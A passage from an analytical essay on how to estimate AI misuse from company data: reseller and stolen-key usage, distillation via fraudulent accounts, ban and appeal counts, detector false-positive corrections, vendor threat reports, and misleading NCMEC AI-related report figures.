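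Such a payment may not even show that the customer used the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three of the resellers, and 46% failed a test of whether they were the models the seller claimed. Resellers' usage figures can also be misleading. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 20 resellers and to the official services. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens. An extra 4,200 tokens makes a 1,000-token request look more than five times as large.

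The researchers could not tell whether those resellers had added hidden text to the requests or misreported the count. At the six services where they could check account balances, the charges matched the reported tokens, and one of these services charged for the extra tokens. An analyst could therefore find a reseller's invoices consistent and still overestimate how much its customers used the model.

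Hou and colleagues also found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and other AI products into an API. Use through these projects produces no bill for the model.

### Accounts in Anthropic's 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on accounts. The September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common each type of misuse is.

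In one case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys during their break-ins. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain that they compromised. A bank's records would list the victim whose key they stole as the payer, so an analyst working from payments would see a lawful business with an unusually high bill.

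Most of the account figures concern what Anthropic calls illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, and Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of secretly doing this with Claude through fraudulent accounts. Each average in the last column is Anthropic's figure divided by the number of accounts.

| Company | Period | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
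|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 5.6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | Ten days | Over 3 million | 273 | About 1,100 |

Moonshot's traffic averages about 56 requests per account over ten days, as we might expect from someone who asks a chatbot five or six questions a day. Zhipu's averages about 11,000. A rule that flagged every account with more than 1,000 requests in ten days would catch Zhipu's average account and miss Moonshot's.

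Traffic was probably spread much less evenly across Moonshot's real accounts. A few may have carried thousands of requests each while others carried none. Moonshot also used a network that resells access, so the same accounts may have carried other customers' requests too, which would make their total traffic higher than Moonshot's share.

Anthropic made these attributions itself, says it has high confidence in them, and competes with the companies it names. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents them as Anthropic's allegations. The request counts are probably more reliable than the names, because Anthropic can count requests in its own logs but has to infer who sent them.

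### Counting accounts is not counting offenders

Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that paid with virtual cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba moved its traffic to the second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, apparently because several companies bought access from the same resellers.

Alibaba's first pool and the accounts that Anthropic counted for Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi total roughly 12,000 accounts for four companies, though some may be counted more than once. An analyst who treated each account as a separate misuser would start the formula for attributable harm with a number about 3,000 times too high.

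Counting accounts can also understate the number of users. Anthropic found that one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

The number of accounts also does not show how the scale of copying changes over time. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Alibaba alone produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times as many, but the one Alibaba pool whose size Anthropic reported had about a fifth as many accounts as those three companies combined.

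Moonshot's case also shows that several parties can stand between a user and the account that is billed. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded questions that people asked its Kimi model through the reseller network to Claude, which answered them. The customers had no reason to think they were using Claude. One of them, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance-camera data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could find this only by reading the request, because the account did not belong to the questioner and was not openly Moonshot's.

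Account locations can be equally misleading. Most of the accounts that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Qian notes that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026. Some of that use was presumably relayed from China, so an estimate of misuse by country based on account locations would attribute too much misuse to Singapore.

A company can copy a model without having its own account. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them through intermediaries. Billing records for those conversations would lead to the intermediaries and their customers, many of whom were presumably doing ordinary work. The records could not show that someone later sold the answers to train another model.

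### Why spending is a poor measure of harm

Copying a model requires many of its answers, but a serious fraud may require only a few. Suppose an AI company has a million paying accounts. A copying operation uses 200 of them and spends $5,000 a month on each. Another 200 belong to fraudsters, who each pay $20 a month and take $50,000 from victims.

The company's investigators have time to examine the 1,000 accounts that spend the most, and all the copying accounts are among them. The investigators will find the accounts behind 99.6% of the money spent on misuse, because the copiers spend $1 million and the fraudsters only $4,000. But they will find none of the fraudsters, who together took $10 million. Examining 1,000 accounts at random would not help much, since five such samples would include only one fraudster on average.

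Even for copying, the number of exchanges is a doubtful measure of harm. Anthropic found that distillation could substantially improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The later exchanges may therefore have added less than the earlier ones, so doubling the number of exchanges would not necessarily double the harm.

One customer behind the reseller account used Claude for about an hour to write a grant application. The proposed research was on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the body's defences. Anthropic describes the work as dual-use, meaning it could help develop medicines or weapons, and reports no crime. If the purpose had been harmful, the bill would not have shown it, because an hour of one customer's use would be a small part of the charges for an account that handled tens of thousands of messages.

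High spending can also come from a harmful business that looks like an ordinary one. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to continue after using up their quota. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

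Ranking accounts by spending might have brought this studio to Anthropic's attention, but would not have distinguished it from a successful companion app. Its bill with Anthropic would also have covered only part of its AI use, because the studio used other companies' models to make pictures and to suggest replies for its human staff. Anthropic did not report how much the users lost. The 25,000 people talked to the characters, but we don't know how many of them paid.

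Spending is even less informative when offenders pay less than the official price. At a 90% discount, $20 buys usage officially priced at $200. An offender with a stolen key pays nothing for the usage, although the key's owner may receive a very large bill.

### How much access is stolen

Researchers have counted the keys that people could steal. They have also deliberately exposed a few keys and recorded what happened to them. Neither measurement shows how much access has been stolen in total.

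Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites for keys that developers had left visible by mistake. They found 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys and tested each one with a harmless request. Only 181 worked, and these appeared on 256 sites. The others included genuine keys that their owners had cancelled. Across all 14 services in the study, exposed keys had been visible for an average of 12 months.

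The researchers consider their counts a lower bound, because they examined only sites' front pages and their software could not recognise every key. But they counted working keys that could be stolen from public pages, and did not measure how many of those keys anyone had used.

Security vendors report larger figures, but these are harder to interpret. GitGuardian reported 23.8 million secrets in code that people published on GitHub in 2024, including passwords and keys for all kinds of services, not only AI. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that detecting a secret doesn't show that it still worked or that anyone exploited it. In Demir and colleagues' data, the raw count of OpenAI keys was almost six times the number that worked.

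In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys, and people used it to generate 100 million tokens. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the researchers had posted the key on Chinese forums and in chat groups where people share access to AI. A key hidden in the code of a little-known website would probably attract less use. The researchers also set up poorly protected relay servers as decoys, which processed 2 billion billed tokens.

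Companies that investigate thefts report much larger losses. Unit 42, the incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves connected stolen credentials to a reseller's service within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges. Many AI companies don't limit usage and send the bill at the end of a cycle, so the account's owner may not notice until then. Okta, which sells identity software, lists three recent losses of nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000. The largest may be the same case Unit 42 describes.

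These examples can't be scaled up to a national or worldwide figure. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the key that Liu and colleagues leaked would have cost its owner $500. If all 181 working OpenAI keys led to the same loss, the total would be about $90,000. If each led to a loss of $1 million, the total would be $181 million. These totals differ by a factor of about 2,000, far beyond Mengesha and colleagues' hundredfold limit. It would help if AI companies published the number of stolen keys they confirm each year and the median charge, as well as the largest.

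Attack counts don't measure how many attackers there are or how much they steal, because one attacker can start thousands of sessions and the decoy servers used to record attacks contain nothing of value. Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI servers between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign whose operators resold the access they obtained. Evidence about resellers is also limited to single cases. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that one unauthorised reseller of Claude accidentally revealed that it had nearly 900 active users.

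Analysts should also separate the charges on a stolen key from any harm done with the model. Zenity Labs observed three operators using its decoy servers to run tools for attacking or probing other systems, but notes that some people who find an open server just want a free chatbot. If a thief resells a company's key and the buyers run up a $600,000 bill writing ordinary software, the company has lost $600,000, but nobody has used AI to harm anyone. If one buyer then uses $10 worth of access to cheat somebody out of $50,000, the estimate of attributable harm should include only the part of that $50,000 that depended on the model. Analysts should report the $600,000 under its own heading, as a loss from theft.

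### What identity checks add

Billing data rarely show whether two accounts with different cards belong to the same person, but an identity check can if the same person verifies both. Qian reports that in April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Anthropic says that signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can trigger a check, and that it bans accounts that fail.

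Identity checks make large pools of accounts more expensive. If every account in Moonshot's network had needed a separate verified person, whoever ran it would have had to find 5,380 people. The checks can also give investigators a name to start from when they can't trace a payment card to anyone.

However, the verified name may not be that of the person misusing the model. When a thief uses a stolen key, the verified person is the victim. When an employee or an app's customer misuses a model, the check covers whoever set up the account. A reseller's customers don't have to verify their identity, and Qian describes recruiters who pay people in poorer countries to complete checks for accounts that others will use. A fraudster who opens an account with their own genuine passport will also pass, because the check doesn't assess intent.

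Some people also never trigger the checks. Qian mentions using Claude from mainland China, which Anthropic doesn't serve, without being asked for identification.

Anthropic checks the identity of only selected users, so if 600 of 1,000 suspicious accounts fail, that doesn't mean 60% of all accounts are fraudulent. Some of the 600 may also belong to honest people who live in unsupported countries or would rather lose an account than upload a passport. Checking a random sample of paying accounts would give a better estimate of how many have a false or borrowed identity, although it would inconvenience many honest customers.

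## Turning flagged accounts into a rate of misuse

Unlike a bank, an AI company can examine what people ask its models to do, but it has too many users to read everything. Automatic detectors pick out suspicious accounts, staff examine some of them, and the company bans those it thinks have broken its rules. To estimate what share of all accounts misuse a model, an analyst also needs to know how many offending accounts the detectors miss and how many innocent ones they flag.

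### How an account gets banned

Detection usually starts with classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories such as harassment or fraud. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models with special prompts or extra training, and says that several can monitor one conversation for different kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists similar tools, along with blocklists and software that compares files with a database of known illegal images.

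Human investigators look for abuse that the classifiers may not recognise. OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 describes searches for activity that people could use to defraud others. Investigations can also begin with a tip. After a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI investigated a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams, and for impersonating law enforcement (*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026).

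Tips from the public may get less attention. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl and reported harmful content through OpenAI's EU reporting system. They weren't reporting crimes by other users, so the result is only weak evidence of how OpenAI handles tips about offenders.

When a company finds a violation, it can warn the user, limit the account or close it. At OpenAI, an automated system tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse. Staff typically review the individual violations that could lead to closure, and users can appeal.

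Classifiers tend to catch clumsy offenders, and leads from WhatsApp identify only people who use WhatsApp. A fraudster who phones victims and asks the model only for polite translations could escape both.

### What ban totals count

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and three editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2025, January 2026 and July 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

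| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may not have. A support page from Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported location and violating the terms of service among the reasons for a ban. The total therefore counts a student who signs up from an unsupported country the same as a blackmailer, and resellers who open accounts in bulk could add thousands to it. The published figures don't separate these groups.

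The description of what counts has also changed. In August 2025 Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy, while both 2026 editions also include violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The count may have widened, or the newer description may just be a fuller explanation of the same count.

Anthropic doesn't publish a matching number of accounts to divide the bans by. The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic has about 40 million customers, but Sacra counted customers who bring in revenue, while the bans include free accounts. Dividing the 11.4 million bans by Sacra's estimate gives 28%, which therefore isn't the share of accounts banned. One person can also account for several bans by opening a new account after each one.

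Appeals give some indication of how many bans were mistakes. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses them to examine a jump in enforcement at Meta. If a company has started blocking innocent material, we might expect more users to appeal and more of them to win.

At Anthropic, the number of appeals per ban hardly changed between the last two periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% (1,700 of 52,000) to 10.6% (42,000 of 398,000). This may mean that a larger share of the 2026 bans were mistakes, or that Anthropic became more willing to reverse its decisions.

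The number of accounts Anthropic wrongly banned in the first half of 2026 depends on how many of the people who didn't appeal had a good case. If none did, the number was about 42,000. If they had a good case as often as those who appealed, it was about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably in between, because innocent people have more reason to appeal but many won't bother.

### The 832 accounts

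Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a much more detailed study of a small group of offenders. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For comparison, Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons in 2025.

The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched the actions in it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the techniques attackers use. They identified 13,873 actions, about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques.

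Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts (67%) used AI to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into. Guru and colleagues use "malware development" broadly. Their examples include code for injecting malicious instructions into other programs, but also tools for managing accounts automatically and for avoiding browser tracking.

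Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second.

The risk score adds together points for the offender's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or possible impact. An account used to write working malware can therefore get a high score even if it has no known victim, so the score doesn't measure harm. The formula for attributable harm multiplies its factors, so it gives zero if no harmful event takes place. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to know which accounts deserve attention before anyone gets hurt. They also wanted to identify inexperienced users who create a dangerous exploit by accident, which isn't misuse in the sense of deliberate harm or lawbreaking.

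The rise from 33% to 56% is too large to be due to chance. If the 832 accounts were split evenly between the two halves, random variation would explain a difference of about 7 percentage points at most. Either the offenders changed, or Anthropic found and selected different ones.

Guru and colleagues selected the 832 accounts because there was enough detail about each one to identify techniques. Someone who spends weeks attacking a company probably leaves more detail than someone who asks for one malicious script, so the selection may favour riskier accounts.

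Suppose that 20% of all cyber offenders are medium risk or higher throughout the year. If these offenders are twice as likely as the others to end up in the study, they will make up 33% of it. If better detection makes them five times as likely, they will make up 56%. The published rise would appear even though their share of all offenders had stayed at 20%.

The researchers acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed, but they point to a change in what offenders asked for. Searching for valid accounts inside a network, which usually happens after a break-in, became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common. This would be good evidence of a change in behaviour if the detectors had stayed the same, but detectors that had become better at spotting break-ins in progress could produce the same pattern.

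The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the study, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that Anthropic was just keeping fuller records of each account. Fuller records would probably have raised that number. But the unchanged median doesn't rule out a change in which accounts the company found.

Anthropic could test the trend by running one fixed version of its detectors over stored records from both halves. This check will become more important if Anthropic repeats the study, because it has used the findings to update its classifiers to catch the highest-risk offenders. That update alone could make the next group of accounts look riskier.

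Anthropic itself notes that the cases in its September 2026 threat report "aren't typical misuse", so they can't reveal a trend either.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

We could estimate the rate of misuse from a count of flagged accounts if we knew how often the detector was wrong. Suppose a service has a million accounts and 100 of them (0.01%) misuse it. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80 of the 100. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent accounts. In total it flags about 1,080 accounts, or 0.108% of all accounts, and only 7% of the flagged accounts are guilty.

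An analyst who treated every flagged account as a misuser would overestimate misuse almost elevenfold. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and they can correct for it with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

> true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share removes the false alarms. Dividing scales the result up to include offenders the detector missed. The subtraction applies the false positive rate to all accounts, including those of offenders, so it removes slightly too much. Subtracting the same rate in the divisor corrects for this. In the example, 0.108% minus 0.1% is about 0.008%, and dividing by 79.9% gives 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

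The formula gives the right answer here because we know the detector's exact error rates. The next table shows the result for the same flagged accounts if the analyst's estimate of the false positive rate is slightly off.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated misusers per million accounts |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 225 |
| 0.10% (correct) | 100 |
| 0.11% | −25 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate either more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative, depending on its direction. False alarms make up 93% of the flags, so a small error in their rate is large compared with the 80 real offenders flagged. Errors in sensitivity matter less. If the analyst assumed 40% instead of 80%, the estimate would double to 200, but it could not turn negative.

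The correction works much better where misuse is common. If 10% of accounts misused the service and the analyst again assumed 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would be 10.01%. The formula might therefore work for a face-swap app that many people use to make fake nudes, but it is close to useless for a chatbot where one user in 10,000 is a fraudster.

Estimating the share of accounts that misuse a model also requires the detector's error rate per account, not per conversation. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations will wrongly flag a much larger share of innocent accounts, because each account may have many conversations. If the errors are independent, an account with 100 innocent conversations has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. Requiring two flags cuts this to about 0.5%, but it also misses an offender who needed only one conversation to misuse the model.

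Companies rarely publish error rates that can be used in the formula. According to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act requires companies to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. But Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that "accuracy" is too vague, and that its literal meaning, the share of all decisions that are correct, is unsuitable when violations are rare. In the example, the detector makes about 1,020 mistakes in a million decisions, so it is 99.9% accurate. A detector that never flagged anyone would make only 100 mistakes and be 99.99% accurate.

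OpenAI's 2024 report has a section on accuracy and possible error rates, but the figure it gives is a 42% improvement in a new version of its moderation model, measured by a score that summarises how well a detector finds violations without raising false alarms. Without the starting score, we can't tell how good the new version is.

Even a full set of test results might not transfer to real use. If half the items in a test are violations, about 99.9% of the items that the example detector flags would be violations. On the service, where only one account in 10,000 is guilty, about 7% of the accounts it flags would be guilty.

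### Getting a rate that people can use

One solution is to measure the false positive rate more precisely, but this requires a very large sample. To estimate a rate of 100 misusers per million to within 20%, the analyst would need to know the false positive rate to within about 0.0016 percentage points. That would mean running the detector on roughly 15 million accounts already known to be innocent.

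Having people review the flagged accounts takes much less work. If reviewers examine all 1,080 and find 80 real misusers, dividing 80 by the sensitivity of 80% gives the correct total of 100, without using the false positive rate. Reviewing a random 300 would probably put the number of misusers among the flagged accounts between about 50 and 110, which is better than a range that includes negative numbers. Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly when distinguishing attackers from security researchers who ask for the same code.

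Reviewers can't tell from flagged accounts how many misusers the detector missed. In the example, 20 misusers remain among almost 999,000 unflagged accounts. If reviewers checked 2,000 of these accounts at random, they would probably find no misusers.

Reviewers can find more of the missed offenders by concentrating on borderline accounts. Most detectors give each account a score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed offenders are among the 10,000 accounts just below the threshold. A random sample of 2,000 of those accounts would include three offenders on average, each representing about five in the group. Reviewers would still need a smaller sample of low-scoring accounts, in case the detector has missed some type of misuse completely.

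An AI company can also check its detectors' sensitivity against offenders that others have found. The security company Cisco Talos, for example, has recovered logs of prompts from attackers' machines. If investigators traced 200 offenders' accounts this way and the detectors had already flagged 120 of them, the detectors' sensitivity for this kind of offender would be about 60%. Sensitivity might be lower for other offenders, since people who leave their logs where investigators can find them may also be careless about what they type.

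A random sample of all accounts avoids the detector's errors, but it has to be very large when misuse is rare. If one account in 10,000 misuses the model, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including no misusers. Finding none would show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. A sample of a million would narrow the estimate to between about 80 and 120 misusers per million, but no company could employ enough people to read that many accounts' records.

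Companies can have a model read the sample instead and pass on only totals for each category. This makes large samples practical and protects users' privacy, because researchers never see the conversations. However, the model also produces false positives. If it wrongly labels 0.1% of innocent accounts as fraudulent, a random sample of a million accounts will contain about 1,000 false alarms, as before. People would still have to check a random selection of the accounts it labelled, perhaps with users' consent or with names and other details removed.

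OpenAI could publish a figure for fraud in the same form as its 0.15% rate for signs of suicidal planning or intent, but detection errors would affect that figure too. If a detector with 80% sensitivity flagged 0.15% of weekly users for fraud, the true rate would be about 0.13% with a false positive rate of 0.05%, but only about 0.06% with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

To make its fraud figure usable, the company would therefore need to report how many accounts were active in a given month, how many the detectors flagged and how many reviewers confirmed. It would also need to estimate sensitivity and explain how it obtained the estimate. Separate figures for free accounts, subscriptions and API accounts would let analysts apply the rate to the right number of paying users. The company could publish all this without revealing how its detectors work.

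### Reports from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's recent threat reports consist mainly of case studies. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media comments and made images about American data centres and tariffs. The report doesn't give the number of accounts in either cluster, so we can't calculate even a minimum for the share of users involved.

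OpenAI found that most of the campaign's posts attracted little or no response, and put the campaign in the lowest category of a scale for how far influence operations spread. Two clusters of banned accounts may therefore represent very little harm.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers an October report that a Russian operation had used ChatGPT to help set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of the centre's published work was apparently original research by local employees who didn't know who they were working for. An analyst who attributed everything the centre published to AI would greatly overstate the model's contribution.

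OpenAI's EU data cover many more actions than the case studies, but they count actions rather than offenders. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that removing one piece of content and closing the account behind it count as two actions. The letter also classes warnings as suspensions, so the suspension figures can include users who received only a warning.

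Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools. This gives a wider view of what attackers do, but cases involving another company's model don't belong in a rate for Gemini users. In an earlier case from Google, a suspected Chinese-linked attacker used Gemini to research targets, plan phishing, get help inside a victim's network and extract data. Cases like this help analysts judge where AI assisted an attack.

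The *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2026), a broad annual review of digital security, includes a chapter on AI. Unless otherwise noted, the report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and compares that period with the previous twelve months. Fixed periods make trends easier to follow than in case reports, which cover whatever investigators have recently finished. But the AI chapter also covers attacks on AI systems, which an analyst would have to separate from misuse because someone can break into a company's chatbot without using AI.

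Adding the companies' cases together would count some offenders more than once. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more of the offenders OpenAI caught seemed to be using several AI models. One group used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video tools. The group could appear in two companies' totals, and neither company would see everything the group did. To remove the duplicates, companies would have to compare accounts, perhaps through an independent body that publishes only the combined total.

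### Looking vigilant and looking safe

AI companies benefit from reporting a large number of bans or a dramatic case, which can reassure customers and governments that they are looking for misuse. Some companies also sell protection against the threats they describe. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) accompanied its November threat report and promoted a product that uses Gemini to defend against attacks. Google therefore has a commercial reason to make the threat sound serious, although that doesn't make its findings wrong.

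Threat reports can serve political aims too. OpenAI presented its June report as part of a mission to build "democratic AI" and emphasised that Chinese operators were targeting American data centres. OpenAI depends on data centres and benefits if people associate opposition to them with a foreign campaign. To its credit, the company also described public concerns about data centres as genuine and reported that the campaign had no meaningful effect beyond its own posts.

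Companies also want their products to look safe. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT flags more scams than it helps people commit. To make that comparison, OpenAI presumably estimated how often people use ChatGPT for scams. Publishing that estimate with its denominator would be more useful than the comparison. The comparison is also a poor measure of harm, because a person who asks about a suspicious message may avoid one loss, while a fraudster can send one AI-written message to thousands of people.

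Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, the company's most capable. Anthropic credits strong safeguards on these models, and it may be right. But fewer people may have had access to some of them, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it found. Knowing what share of each model's misuse its detectors catch would help show which explanation is correct.

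A published rate could make a company with better detection look worse. Suppose two companies each have 100 misusers per million accounts, and one finds 80 of them while the other finds 20. If both publish only confirmed cases, the first will appear to have four times as much misuse, which may discourage companies from improving detection. If both also publish their sensitivity, 80% and 20%, anyone can calculate that their true rates are the same. A company could still exaggerate its sensitivity to make its estimated rate look lower, so an outside auditor should test the detectors on cases the company hasn't seen.

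## Reading the reports that companies file with authorities

AI companies choose whether to publish their ban counts, but the law requires them to report some crimes. In the United States, an online company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation that passes the reports to police. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. Totals from these bodies count reports, and the number of reports can change greatly while the amount of crime stays the same, so they are not necessarily more trustworthy than a company's own statistics.

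### Why the number of reports changes

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 21.3 million reports for that year, 99% of them from companies. Just over 300 companies filed reports, and five of those companies filed more than 75% of the reports, so a new practice at one large company can noticeably change the national total.

US law requires companies to report the abuse they know about, but not to look for it. If a company starts scanning more of its files, it will probably file more reports even if its servers hold no more illegal images than before.

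New legal duties also increase the number of reports. In 2024 Congress added child sex trafficking and online enticement to the crimes that companies must report. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes a rise in companies' trafficking reports, from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, directly to that law.

The number of reports can also fall for reasons unrelated to crime. In *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*, Coffren (2025) testified for NCMEC that its total dropped from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. About 8.7 million of that drop came from a new feature that lets companies bundle reports about the same widely shared material. NCMEC attributes the other 7 million to reduced reporting by a few platforms and to encryption, which stops companies from seeing what users send.

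A company can also file several reports about one user, so the number of reports can exceed the number of offenders. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, filed over 135,000 reports in 2025. Most had too little information about the user for police to act on. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), the company later resubmitted all its past reports with more detail. Fernández (2026), writing for xAI, says the resubmitted reports covered 28,255 users. If those users account for all 135,000 reports, xAI filed about five per user.

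xAI filed another 127,000 reports in the first 16 weeks of 2026, about three times its daily rate in 2025. If that number includes resubmitted reports, part of the increase is just the same cases appearing twice.

### From 4,700 reports to 1.5 million

NCMEC began tracking reports connected with generative AI in 2023. It counted 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of Amazon's contained information that police could use.

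The public first heard about the increase in July 2025, when the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". The next day, the newspaper added a correction saying that the total included attempts to make images as well as finished ones (Techdirt, *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, 2026), but the correction was still wrong about most of the reports.

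In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gave a slightly lower figure of 440,419 for the same six months, compared with 6,835 in the first half of 2024. It called the increases alarming but did not break the number down. *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI and Evolving Exploitation* (2025), from the trade site HSToday, then described a surge in "AI-generated exploitation".

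The choice of starting point made the rise look even steeper. In December, Coffren told the Senate that NCMEC had received 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 440,419 in the first half of 2025, "a 6,343% increase". That percentage compares 440,419 with the 6,835 reports from the first half of 2024, which is a 64-fold rise. About 60,000 of the 2024 reports arrived in the second half of the year, so the rise from then to the first half of 2025 was about sevenfold.

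Coffren said the rise was partly due to a few AI companies starting to screen for known abuse images. But according to a footnote to the testimony, the volume of these detections was a sign of how many offenders were using AI. That doesn't follow if a company found the images in its own training data, because they could be there without any offender having used AI.

A January 2026 Bloomberg investigation, republished by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), found that Amazon had scanned data it collected for training models. Amazon's software compared each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images of real victims. A spokesperson said that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material, and that it had deliberately set a loose standard for a match, which produced many false positives.

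Amazon (2026) later told the Senate in an April letter that it had filed 1,098,047 reports. Human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of them as abuse material, and Amazon had retracted the other 99.6%, or about 250 false alarms for every real find. According to its transparency report, the company had scanned billions of items, so the software wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand. Even that low rate produced mostly false alarms because real finds were so rare, and detectors for rare misuse have the same problem.

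Nearly three-quarters of the 1.5 million reports therefore involved no AI-generated images, and almost all of those involved no abuse images either.

The original interpretation persisted after Bloomberg's investigation. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to NCMEC in March that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing" and cited the 440,419 reports as evidence. In the same letter, he cited Bloomberg's article, but only as a reason to worry about abuse material in training data.

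### One checkbox for several different things

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had wondered about Amazon's numbers since July and wrote to NCMEC the day Bloomberg published. In her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (Pfefferkorn, 2026), she blamed much of the confusion on the reporting form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI".

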